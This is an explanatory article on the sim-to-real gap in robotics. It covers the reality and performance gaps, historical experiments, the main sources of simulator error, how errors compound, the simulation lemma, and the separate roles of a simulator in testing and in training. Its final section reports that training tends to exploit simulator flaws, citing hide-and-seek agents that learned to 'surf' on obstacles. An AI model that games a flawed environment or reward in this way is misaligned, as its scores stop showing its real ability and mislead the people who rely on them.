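# The Sim-to-Real Gap: How Well Models Trained or Tested in Simulation Work in the Real World

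## What is the sim-to-real gap, and why is simulation used at all?

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a machine-learning model performs in a simulation and how it performs in the real conditions the simulation represents. Most of what researchers know about it comes from robotics, where engineers often train a robot's control software on a simulated machine and then copy it to a physical one. The same problem arises wherever people train or test a model in simulation, including for self-driving cars and, more recently, software agents built on language models.

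The sim-to-real gap can be large, as an example from surgical robotics shows. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to take a retractor, the instrument that holds tissue out of the way during an operation, from a surgeon's hand. One version of the software received the full picture from a camera on the robot's wrist. It grasped the retractor in 88% of 50 simulated attempts, but in only 22% of attempts on the real arm, beside a draped model of an abdomen. Another version received the picture with everything except the instrument blanked out, and it succeeded in 94% of attempts in simulation and 90% on the real arm. The simulated results differed by only three attempts in 50, so they could not have been used to predict that only one version would work on the real arm.

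The simulator here is a program that stands in for part of the real world. It computes what the robot's camera and joint sensors would register, and what would move if the robot acted. The software being tested is a policy, a trained model that maps what a system observes to what it does. This one turns pictures, depth readings and joint angles into the next two seconds of arm movement. Training a policy means adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Wang and colleagues used imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations, and a script inside the simulator produced all 1,500 of their demonstrations. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a reward. Testing a policy means running it with its numbers fixed and counting the successes. A simulator can be used for training, testing or, as here, both.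 Roboticists call it zero-shot transfer when a policy goes from the simulator to the real machine with no further training on real data.

### Why people simulate

The obvious reason to use simulation is that it saves money and labor, and the price of the robot is often the smaller part of the saving. The SO-101, a popular 3D-printed arm, costs about $120 to $150 in parts. Even so, *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reports that studies on physical robots typically run only tens of attempts per condition. Its own benchmark for the arm has 916 simulated episodes and 45 real-world episodes as a check. A simulator resets automatically, but in a physical trial someone has to lay out the objects, watch the attempt, judge it and put everything back. For the retractor study, two surgeons defined 50 ways of presenting the instrument, and the team then had to re-create each one from photographs for every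 policy.

Simulation can also run faster than real time. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey, gives the example of Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs both the physics and the training on one graphics processor. Its developers reported speedups of two to three orders of magnitude over pipelines that compute the physics on an ordinary processor, and researchers have used it to train four-legged robots to walk in minutes. Raw speed somewhat overstates the benefit, because it leaves out the work of building scenes and discarding bad episodes.

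Simulation lets robots practice events that are dangerous or rare in the real world. A legged robot has to fall to learn to get up, and a robotic hand needs many slips to learn to recover a slipping object. Real falls break things and real slips are infrequent, but a simulator can repeat either a thousand times without damaging any hardware.

Simulation also provides labels, the correct answers that a model learns from. On a real table, somebody must measure or estimate where an object lies and how hard the gripper presses on it, but a simulator already stores both values. The script that produced the retractor demonstrations chose its grasps using the instrument's exact position, which no camera on the real arm could have supplied.

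The last reason is repeatability. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider it impossible to repeat an experiment exactly on real robots, because the hardware and its surroundings never behave in quite the same way twice. In a simulator, an engineer can restore a saved moment, change only the friction, and see whether the outcome changes. But the engineer can't assume the result holds for real rubber or steel until somebody has checked the simulator against measurements.

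### The reality gap and the performance gap

People use "sim-to-real gap" loosely for two things, which Aljalbout and colleagues separate. The reality gap is the set of differences between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score in the real world.

The reality gap has two main parts. The first concerns dynamics, or how things move:

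$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, everything relevant about the robot and its surroundings at one instant, and $a$ is the action the robot takes. $T(\cdot\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state after that action, with the dot standing for any next state. $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the definition doesn't specify which measure to use. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over states and actions from the real environment. The formula therefore gives the average difference between what happens next in simulation and in reality when both robots are in the same situation and receive the same command.

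The second part concerns perception:

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

$O(\cdot\mid s)$ gives the probability of each possible sensor reading when the world is in state $s$. We now compare what the simulated and real cameras record when both face the same scene.

For the performance gap one first needs a score. Aljalbout and colleagues use the standard one from reinforcement learning, the expected discounted return:

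$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,\pi(b_t))\right]$$

The Greek letter $\pi$ is the policy. At each time step $t$, up to a last step $T$ (a plain number here, not the function above), the policy acts on its belief $b_t$, a running estimate of the state that it builds from past observations and actions. $R$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The performance gap is then

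$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

$J$ is the success rate if the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ignoring discounting. For the retractor policy that received the full camera picture, $J_{\text{sim}}$ is 0.88 and $J_{\text{real}}$ is 0.22, so the gap is 0.66.

The performance gap is much easier to measure than the difference in dynamics. Nobody has an exact formula for $T_{\text{real}}$, so researchers can only sample it, one real movement at a time, and the result depends on which movements they sample. Measuring the performance gap only requires counting successes in simulation and in the real world, which is presumably why papers mostly report that.

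### How a poor simulator can give a small performance gap

Suppose a cart moves at 1 metre per second in simulation but at 0.8 metres per second in reality when given the same command. A policy that drives for five seconds and then stops will cover five metres in simulation but only four in reality, so it stops a metre short. A policy that drives until its camera shows a line on the floor will stop at the line in both, though it takes a little longer in reality. The simulator's speed error is the same for both policies, but it changes where the cart stops only under the first.

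Something like this happened with the retractor. The simulator was a very crude copy of surgery, with no soft tissue at all and the instrument modeled as a rigid object in a compliant hand. But the best policy only had to find a flat metal shaft and close a gripper on it, and its success rate was just four percentage points lower on the real arm than in simulation. Wang and colleagues also trained five variants that received the same kinds of input from the same simulator but differed in their training data or in how the demonstrations moved. Across the six policies, the performance gap ranged from 2 to 32 points. Each policy had 50 attempts, so a single attempt could account for the difference between a 2-point gap and a 4-point gap, but not between 2 and 32. The worst of the six had learned from demonstrations with abrupt changes of direction, which left little margin for error when the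 real arm drifted.

The same pattern appears in *HANDFUL* (2026), a study of dexterous robot hands. Its nine grasping policies averaged 94.7% in simulation and scored close to one another, but their results varied widely on the real robot. Performance dropped less for policies that made more stable contact with the object. Truong and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a lower-fidelity simulator can lead to better real-world navigation, which *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) describes as counter-intuitive. The result is less surprising once the two gaps are considered separately. One plausible explanation is that a cruder simulator has fewer false details for a policy to learn.

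Shanghai AI Laboratory describes a more extreme example, Real2Render2Real, which turns a phone scan of an object and one video of a person handling it into thousands of rendered robot demonstrations. The system copies the object's motion from the video with collisions switched off, so it doesn't compute the effects of the robot's actions. Policies trained on the rendered demonstrations still matched policies trained on 150 demonstrations by people operating real robots. This method works when only the object's path matters, so it cannot work for tasks that depend on force.

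A policy can also do better in simulation than in the real world. Hickok built a careful simulated replica of a real workspace, where one policy dropped an object into a bin in nine of nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. Hickok's main explanation is that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it away. Nine episodes is a small sample, but one wrong mass in an otherwise good simulator seems to have caused most of the difference.

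The performance gap also has weaknesses as a measure. Because it is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a policy did better in simulation or in reality, which matters a great deal to anyone about to run a real robot. All five policies that Hickok tested in both did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. A small gap also doesn't mean that a policy is good. The retractor variant with the smallest gap, 2 points, kept the tissue properly in place in only 34% of real attempts, against 78% for the best policy. Aljalbout and colleagues state the goal of sim-to-real transfer as making the performance gap as small as possible. Taken literally, a robot that fails every time in both simulation and reality would achieve that goal perfectly. Engineers want a high $J_{\text{real}}$, and the gap matters because $J_{\text{sim}}$ is usually the number that is practical to measure.

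### From drawn roads to thousands of simulated robots

Researchers were already training driving systems on simulated data in the 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Training it on real images would have required examples of roads in varied light and from many positions, and changing the camera's angle would have meant collecting them again. Pomerleau instead wrote a program that generated images of roads, and trained the network on 1,200 of them. On new simulated roads, the network chose a steering direction within two steps of the correct one, out of 45, about 90% of the time. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Another system at the university, built on conventional image processing, drove the course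 twice as fast, but such systems had taken many months to tune, while the network had trained in half an hour.

A drive along one path in good weather is weak evidence, and it can't be used to calculate a performance gap because a steering score and a completed drive are measured in different units. The perception gap was small because the network's images were only 30 by 32 pixels, and Pomerleau remarked that at that resolution it is hard to tell a real road from a drawn one. His later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a network that learned on the real van from a human driver's reactions in under five minutes. Such quick training removed much of the original reason for using drawn roads. Simulation was still useful because a competent driver rarely shows how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake, while a simulator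 can show this as often as needed.

Others doubted that simulated robots were useful. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, presented in 1991 and published in 1992, Brooks considered it nearly certain that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". He pointed out that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they appear to measure.

In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested that warning experimentally in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. Their robot was the Khepera, a cylinder less than six centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how it moved and sensed, built a simulator from the measurements, and evolved small neural networks inside it. They started with 64 random networks, scored them, bred new ones from the better ones, and repeated the process. A run for the obstacle-avoidance task took about 40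 minutes on a workstation of the time. The same trials on the real robot, at 20 seconds each, would have taken about eleven hours.

They set the random noise in the simulated sensors and motors to zero, to the level they had measured on the real robot, or to twice that level, and did five runs at each level for each of two tasks. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. At the measured level, the average scores were 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for seeking a light. The averages were 6.2 and 5.6 without noise, and 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise.

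In simulation, one network from the noise-free simulator circled the room endlessly by turning exactly ninety degrees at each wall. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because the network was blind on one side, it eventually hit things. Too much noise also did harm. One network had come to depend on random jolts to its sensor readings to move forward, and it jittered on the spot on the real robot, which had less noise. The researchers scored the robot by their own judgement, on five runs per condition, and acknowledged that it was unusually easy to simulate. They expected the method to become less feasible as robots and surroundings grew more complicated. Still, the result partly answers Brooks by showing that a simulator can work for a simple robot if somebody measures the robot first.

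Deep learning revived interest in the subject from about 2016. Deep networks need far more experience than a physical robot can easily collect, and simulators became able to run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Researchers also began training models in many varied versions of a simulator, a method called domain randomization. Aljalbout and colleagues credit mass simulation with much of the progress since then, including four-legged robots that cross rough ground, robotic hands that manipulate objects, and racing drones that have beaten human champions.

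### Simulated data and generated data

"Synthetic data" now covers much more than simulator output. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the term for any data that a model produces, and divides it into simulated data, from a physics engine, and generated data, from a learned model. The term "sim-to-real gap" applies to programs that encode rules about some part of the world. Pomerleau's road generator did not compute the effects of steering, so it had an $O$ and no $T$, but it encoded the geometry of a road seen from a van, which determined the correct steering direction. When one language model writes text to train another, there is usually no such set of rules to compare with the real ones. The text may be wrong or repetitive, but those are separate problems with different remedies.

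Whether a generator counts as a simulator depends on what it is used for, not how it was built. A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot would observe after an action. Researchers have trained policies inside one called UniSim and then moved them to real robots. A world model used this way is a simulator and has a reality gap like any other, but it is harder to inspect than a physics engine. When a physics engine is wrong, an engineer can usually find the faulty parameter or missing mechanism. A world model's errors are spread across its weights, and the main way to find them is to compare its predictions with what a real robot does.

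## Where do simulations differ from reality, and how do small errors grow?

A simulator can be wrong about how things move, what sensors measure, how the robot's motors respond, or what counts as success. Aljalbout and colleagues list the known sources of error and the symptom each tends to cause on a real robot, and Shanghai AI Laboratory adds tests for telling the sources apart. Even a small error can matter a great deal because a robot takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next.

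### Contact, materials and parameters

Contact is probably the hardest part of a robot's physics to simulate accurately. When a real gripper closes on a mug, the materials deform slightly under pressure, the friction depends on how fast they slide, and the contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Computing all of this would be slow, so simulators typically reduce the contact to a few points and use a simplified rule for friction. A robot whose policy was trained with that rule may let real objects slip out of its grasp.

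Physics engines also differ in how they stop solid objects from overlapping. Classical methods forbid overlap, while MuJoCo, a widely used engine, allows a little and pushes the objects apart, which makes the computation smoother. Shanghai AI Laboratory considers this harmless for many tasks, and allowing some overlap can even represent a rubber fingertip better than treating it as perfectly rigid. But when a part has to fit tightly into a hole, the simulated part may slide in where the real one would jam.

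Most robot simulators treat every object and robot part as rigid. Real arms bend and vibrate under load, and their gears have some free play. For cloth, cables, food and soft tissue, a simulator needs a model of how the material deforms. One such method, Incremental Potential Contact, guarantees under certain assumptions that soft bodies never pass through each other, but someone still has to measure how stiff a particular sponge is.

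A simulator with the right equations can still give wrong answers if the numbers in them are wrong. Mass, friction and inertia can be hard to measure, and some properties change as parts wear or warm up. A policy trained with the wrong values may overshoot its target or stop short. Working out the values from recorded movements is also hard, because different combinations of motor strength, payload and controller settings can produce nearly the same motion. An engineer can therefore match the recordings closely with the wrong values and discover the error only when the robot carries a different load. If the simulator leaves out a mechanism, such as cable twisting, no choice of values will correct the omission.

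Simulators also compute motion in small time steps, and the errors from these steps add up over long tasks. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, warns that overly large steps and simplified contact physics can produce movements that look plausible but don't match what a real robot would do. Watching a simulation is therefore a poor way to check its accuracy.

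### Motors, delays and sensors

A policy usually outputs a target position or speed, which software and electronics then convert into motor current. Most simulators assume that the motor delivers exactly the requested torque instantly. Real motors lag behind the command and may not move at all when the command is very small. Manufacturers also build in filters and safety limits that users usually can't inspect. As a result, the real robot may move late or jerkily, especially at high speed.

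Simulators rarely model batteries, which are another source of error. The voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of power, so a mobile robot can run short of torque during a fast movement, when it needs torque most. Simulated communication is nearly perfect, but on a real robot messages arrive late or not at all, and many robots respond to a long interruption by slowing to a safe stop. If the simulation leaves out these interruptions, the policy is never trained on that behaviour.

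Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion caused by recording a moving scene one row at a time. A simulated depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, typically returns a clean value everywhere, while a real one leaves gaps on shiny or transparent surfaces. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to imitate a real sensor, but real noise varies with distance, surface and temperature, and often persists from one reading to the next. A policy can average out independent errors over several readings, but not an error that stays the same. The robot may then carry out a sensible plan in slightly the wrong place, or fail only under certain lighting.

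Touch is especially difficult to simulate. Many touch sensors use optics inside the fingertip to record how a soft skin deforms, so a simulator has to model both the skin and the optics accurately.

### People, starting conditions and success criteria

Simulated people usually follow set paths and react to the robot in a few basic ways, while real people's behavior depends on context and isn't always rational. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, for example, a robot can learn to keep going, which would be dangerous around someone who doesn't.

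A simulator may also start the robot in the wrong situations. It can place an object at an exact position and speed that nobody could reproduce on a real table, and it may leave out objects and layouts that the robot will encounter. If it does, the robot's real-world failures cluster around what was left out, even if the physics is accurate.

The success criterion can also be wrong. Shanghai AI Laboratory gives the example of a simulator that counts an insertion as successful because the part reached the right depth, although the part wouldn't hold in a real fixture. Better physics wouldn't correct that score, because the simulated and real tests measure different things. A related problem is a simulated reward that depends on information no real sensor provides, such as the exact moment of every collision.

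### Finding the source of an error

Each of these errors needs a different remedy, so engineers have to identify the cause before changing anything. The main test for dynamics is command replay, in which an engineer sends the same sequence of commands to the simulated and real robots and compares how they move. The policy makes no decisions during the replay, so its reactions can't hide or enlarge the difference. To check the sensors, the engineer compares simulated and real readings from matching states. Breaking down the results by object and layout reveals problems with starting conditions, and comparing simulated successes with physical outcomes reveals problems with the success criterion.

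*A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment* (2026) used replay to compare 200 simulated cube pushes with the same pushes on a real Franka arm. The real arm's path differed from the simulated one by less than a centimetre on average, and the differences were largest while the arm was touching the cube. The paper concludes that measuring or varying the cube's mass and the table's friction would help more than refining how the simulated arm moves through empty space. However, the comparison does not separate errors in the simulated physics from the real controller's failure to follow its commands exactly. It is also useful only for slow movements, where momentum matters little.

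Replay can also expose mismatches in how the simulated and real systems record the same pose. *FactoryBench* (2026) replayed 1,155 recorded pick-and-place episodes from a UR3, a small industrial arm, in simulation. The joint angles differed by 3.65 degrees on average and the tool's position by about 13 millimetres, but the median difference in the tool's orientation was 2,605 milliradians (about 149 degrees). Joint errors averaging 3.65 degrees could turn the tool by only about 20 degrees, even if the errors in all six joints added up in the same direction. A more likely explanation is that the two systems describe orientation differently, and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* lists mismatched coordinate frames among the causes of the gap.

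Measuring several quantities helps to narrow down the cause. *DeepInsight II* (2026) compared two versions of a humanoid robot's controller in simulation and on hardware. The error in joint position was about 22% larger on the real robot for both versions, while the error in joint speed was 1.6% larger for one and 10.5% larger for the other. The paper associates position errors with a steady bias and speed errors with delay or damping, so the version with the 10.5% increase probably also has a timing problem. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) likewise scores the robot's response to commands, the object's behaviour, the stages of the task and the final result separately.

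Replay becomes less reliable once the robot touches something. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replays recorded real movements in a simulator, and reports that a slight error in an object's starting position can change the timing of contact and turn a real success into a simulated failure. It therefore tries each replay up to eight times, moving the object by up to a centimetre along each axis and rotating it, until one attempt works. This is a reasonable way to obtain a matching simulated episode, but a success on the eighth attempt is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

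Engineers can also look for a sim-to-real gap after a robot fails. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) studied robots that plan using a learned model of what each skill, such as pushing, will achieve. When an action fails, the system rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the action. It attributes the failure to the learned model's prediction if the simulated outcome matches the real one, and to the sim-to-real gap if it doesn't. The comparison uses relations such as whether one object is on another, so it should be less sensitive to small placement errors than an exact replay.

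Shanghai AI Laboratory describes how such a diagnosis might work for a group of robots that open kitchen drawers. At one site, the robots grip the handle correctly but the pull stalls. In a simulated copy of the scene, the robot approaches the same way and opens the drawer easily, so the error is probably in the simulated drawer. Pulling the real drawer with a force sensor then reveals a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks.

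An engineer can check a simulated movement without a robot by repeating it in simulation with a smaller time step. If the movement no longer succeeds, the original success probably depended on a numerical error.

### Why errors compound

Small errors can grow because a policy's actions affect its next input. If a robot reaches too far to the left, its next camera picture may show a position that never came up in training. Its next action is then likely to be worse, which can take it further from the situations it learned to handle. A model that labels photographs doesn't have this problem because it makes each prediction separately, so a mistake on one photograph doesn't make the next one harder.

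Suppose the labelling model and the robot each make a mistake once in 1,000 predictions. Over 100 photographs, the labelling model averages 0.1 mistakes. If the robot can never recover and fails every step from its first mistake onward, it averages about 4.9 failed steps out of 100. Over 200 steps, it averages about 18.8, nearly four times as many, while the labelling model's average only doubles to 0.2 mistakes over 200 photographs.

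Ross and Bagnell proved a general version of this for imitation learning in 2010. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory's summary, a policy with error probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator would encounter can incur an extra cost of order $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, because it has $T$ chances to make a first mistake and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ later steps. The extra cost grows much more slowly if the robot can recover. For a policy that also learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to, a later result gives an extra cost proportional to $uT$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to an expert's remaining cost.

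An inaccurate simulator can cause the same problem even if the policy is perfect in simulation. At each step, the real robot ends up somewhere slightly different from where the simulated one would, and these differences can accumulate.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how large the performance gap can become. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* because they were designing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be. If every transition probability and average reward in the model is close enough to the true value, a policy's return in the model will be close to its true return. The accuracy required increases with the number of states and the number of steps.

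Later versions measure the simulator's error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is also the most that the simulator and reality can differ on the probability of any event. Suppose this distance is at most $\delta$ for every state and action, the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both worlds, and the policy observes the full state. Then

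$$\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a short proof, which goes as follows.

Let $V(s)$ be the return that the policy can expect from state $s$ onward. It equals the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state $s'$. When we subtract the simulated value from the real one, the immediate rewards cancel:

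$$V_{\text{real}}(s)-V_{\text{sim}}(s)=\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')]\right)$$

Now add and subtract $\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]$ inside the brackets. The difference splits into two parts:

$$\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]\right)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[V_{\text{real}}(s')-V_{\text{sim}}(s')\right]$$

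The left-hand part is the cost of one wrong step. It averages the same values over two sets of probabilities that differ by at most $\delta$. The values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the return from earning 1 at every step forever, so this part is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The right-hand part is the gap that remains from the next state onward. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap from any state, this part is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore

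$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound.

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the maximum return is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. If the per-step error is 0.001, the bound is $0.99\times0.001/0.01^2=9.9$. So a simulator that is wrong by at most a tenth of a percentage point at each step can misestimate a policy's return by nearly a tenth of the maximum. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because an error can occur at any of about 100 steps that matter, and each error can affect about 100 steps' worth of reward. Errors in the reward are much less harmful. According to Lobel and Parr's formula, a reward error of 0.001 per step adds at most 0.1 to the error in the return, because it doesn't change what happens next.

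Lobel and Parr also found that the usual bound is too pessimistic when errors are large. It counts a fresh divergence at every step, even though a simulated robot and a real one that have already diverged can't diverge a second time. They derived the largest gap that is actually possible. For a discount of 0.99 and a maximum return of 100, the two formulas give:

| Per-step error $\delta$ | Usual bound | Largest possible gap |
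|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

In their worst-case example, a robot in one world earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other world, it has a 0.001 chance at each step of getting permanently stuck in a state where it earns nothing. With a discount of 0.99, its return is 100 in the first world and about 91 in the second. With a discount of 0.999, which makes rewards about ten times further ahead matter, the same chance of getting stuck would cut the return to half its maximum.

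The possible loss doubles when engineers use the simulator to choose a policy. The simulated score may be 9.9 too high for the chosen policy and 9.9 too low for the policy that works best in reality, so the chosen policy could score up to 19.8 lower than the best one in the real world. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar limit of $2H^2\delta$ for tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$. In the paper's test, a policy trained in simulation to push a puck failed in all six attempts on a real robot.

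### Why real gaps are often smaller

The lemma describes a worst case, in which the simulator makes its largest error at every step and each error costs as much future reward as possible. Real errors are rarely that consistent or that costly. A textbook by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an exact formula for the gap, which we can write as

$$J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\text{sim}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]\right]$$

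The sum runs over the states that the policy visits in simulation, so an error in a state it never reaches adds nothing. An error also adds nothing if the real and simulated next states lead to the same expected future reward. A robot that ends up a centimetre to one side can often see this and correct its path, so its future reward hardly changes. The terms can also be positive or negative, so some errors cancel out.

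Total variation can also exaggerate small physical differences. Suppose that a simulated arm always stops at exactly 50 centimetres and the real one at exactly 50.1. The two outcomes never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. This makes the bound useless, even though a millimetre may not matter to the task. Engineers therefore can't calculate the performance gap from an error in millimetres measured in a replay test. The lemma is more useful for showing how quickly the possible gap grows with the length of a task.

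The real gap can also be larger than the lemma suggests, because the lemma assumes that the policy observes the true state. More accurate dynamics would probably have done little for the retractor policy that received the full camera image, since its errors came mainly from that image.

### Why a floor is easier to simulate than a rope, a glass of wine or a person

A floor hardly moves or changes shape, and a walking robot touches it only with its feet, so the simulator mainly needs to model the floor's shape and friction. Real floors have debris and slippery patches, but a robot can often correct a small slip with its next step. Shanghai AI Laboratory considers ordinary rigid-body physics sufficient for most walking.

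A rope can bend at any point along its length, so a simulator has to track the positions of many points along it. How the rope moves depends on its stiffness, how it twists and how it rubs against itself, and a camera doesn't show any of these directly. If the simulated rope ends up in a slightly different loop from the real one, the same pull may tighten a knot in simulation and undo it in reality.

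A glass of wine combines several of the problems above. The glass is transparent, so a depth camera may return gaps where it stands, and a secure grip depends on friction. The wine can also slosh, and Aljalbout and colleagues list complex fluid flow among the phenomena so sensitive to starting conditions that even a perfect model couldn't reproduce a particular run. A robot can avoid much of the sloshing by moving slowly, but it can't reverse a spill if one happens.

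People are even harder to simulate because there are no equations for what someone will do next. An engineer can measure a floor's friction once and use the value for many policies. But people react to the robot, so recordings of how they behaved around one policy may not show how they would behave around another.

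## Why do testing and training ask different things of a simulator?

People use simulators to predict how well a policy will work and to generate the experience a policy learns from. An error that spoils one use may do little harm to the other. Paull and Courchesne drew this distinction in *On Assessing the Value of Simulation for Robotics* (2020), calling the simulator a "predictor" in the first role and a "teacher" in the second. They thought roboticists often confused the two. They also recalled an old saying in the field, "simulators are doomed to succeed", which expresses the suspicion that everything works in simulation.

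Command replay helps engineers find a simulator's errors, but Paull and Courchesne considered this kind of comparison a poor measure of the simulator's value. The comparison counts differences that don't matter to the task, and it doesn't show whether a policy could learn anything useful in the simulator.

### A measure for each use

Courchesne, Censi and Paull (2021), in *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains*, proposed separate measures. For prediction, they check whether simulation and reality agree on which policy is better in every pair, and add up the disagreements. A total of zero means the simulator puts the policies in the right order, even if every score is wrong.

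For training, they count how much real data the simulator saves:

$$V_{\text{learn}} = N_{\text{real only}} - N_{\text{sim first}}$$

$N_{\text{real only}}$ is the number of real samples that a policy needs to reach its final performance when it trains without a simulator. $N_{\text{sim first}}$ is the number it needs to reach the same performance if it trains in simulation first. The result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. Nobody can calculate it if the policy can't train on the real robot, for example because it learns from exact object positions that only a simulator provides.

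They tried both measures on Duckietown, a platform where small robot cars drive around model streets. For prediction, they used ten controllers that people had submitted to a lane-following competition, and scored them on how far they drove and how long they lasted, up to 60 seconds. They then changed the simulator's settings one at a time. One setting, the wheel trim, makes the car pull to one side, and its correct value was zero because the real car had been calibrated to drive straight. The ranking was most accurate at zero. The measure also suggested that the simulated camera was too blurry, which is harder to check directly.

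For training, a neural network learned to copy an expert driver. Its score was the number of seconds it drove, with deductions for leaving the lane. Using only real data, it levelled off at about 55 after 9,000 samples. The researchers then trained it first in simulators with the camera tilted at three different angles:

| Simulated camera angle | Real score before any real training | Real samples needed to reach about 55 | Real samples saved |
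|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 4.0 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 19° | 47.4 | 250 | 8,750 |
| 35° | 5.4 | 750 | 8,250 |

The 3° and 35° cameras almost ruined zero-shot transfer, but they reduced the saving in real data by less than a tenth. Presumably the network had still learned what a lane looks like and how to follow it, and needed only a few hundred real pictures to adjust to the camera. Someone who can't collect those pictures doesn't benefit from the saving, so the right measure for training also depends on whether the network will be trained further on real data. The experiment covers one learning algorithm on one small map, and the savings could be much smaller elsewhere.

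### Two invented simulators

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 85%, 70% and 55%, and an engineer tests them in two simulators, one strict and one chaotic. In the strict simulator, every policy scores 20 percentage points below its real success rate. The chaotic simulator randomly shakes the table and changes the lighting and the objects' weights, so even good policies usually fail.

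| Policy | Real success | Strict simulator | Chaotic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 34% |
| C | 55% | 35% | 29% |

The strict simulator works well for testing because it ranks the policies correctly, and its scores are also right once the engineer adjusts for the 20 points. But suppose each attempt takes ten minutes to compute. Testing all the policies 100 times each would take 50 hours, while training a new policy over a million attempts would take 19 years on the same computer.

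The chaotic simulator's scores are meaningless, but a policy trained there has to cope with so many disturbances that it may do very well at a real table, where nothing shakes.

If the strict simulator took exactly 20 points off every possible policy's score, and ran fast enough, it would be ideal for training as well, because subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best. But the engineer has checked only three policies. Training would try millions of others, and some might score well because of a simulator error that A, B and C never ran into.

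In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) give an example of how much speed matters for training. They trained a four-legged robot to find its way through buildings, either with full physics for the legs or in a crude simulator that just moved the robot's body to its next position. In a separate comparison with another robot, the crude simulator provided ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. On a real Spot robot, policies from the crude simulator reached the goal in all 15 attempts, while policies from two simulators with leg physics succeeded in 40% and about two-thirds of theirs. A simulator without leg physics can't predict whether a robot will trip, but it was enough here because Spot comes with a good walking controller, so the policy only had to choose a direction and speed.

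### Why training finds a simulator's errors

A training algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises its score, whether the higher score comes from good driving or from faulty physics. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the best solutions in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator models badly. This is plausible because a shortcut that is physically impossible can score higher than any solution that would work in reality. In a well-known example, agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek learned to "surf" on top of obstacles.

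Testing a finished policy involves no such search. A fault in the simulator affects the score only if the policy happens to encounter it or learned to use it during training.

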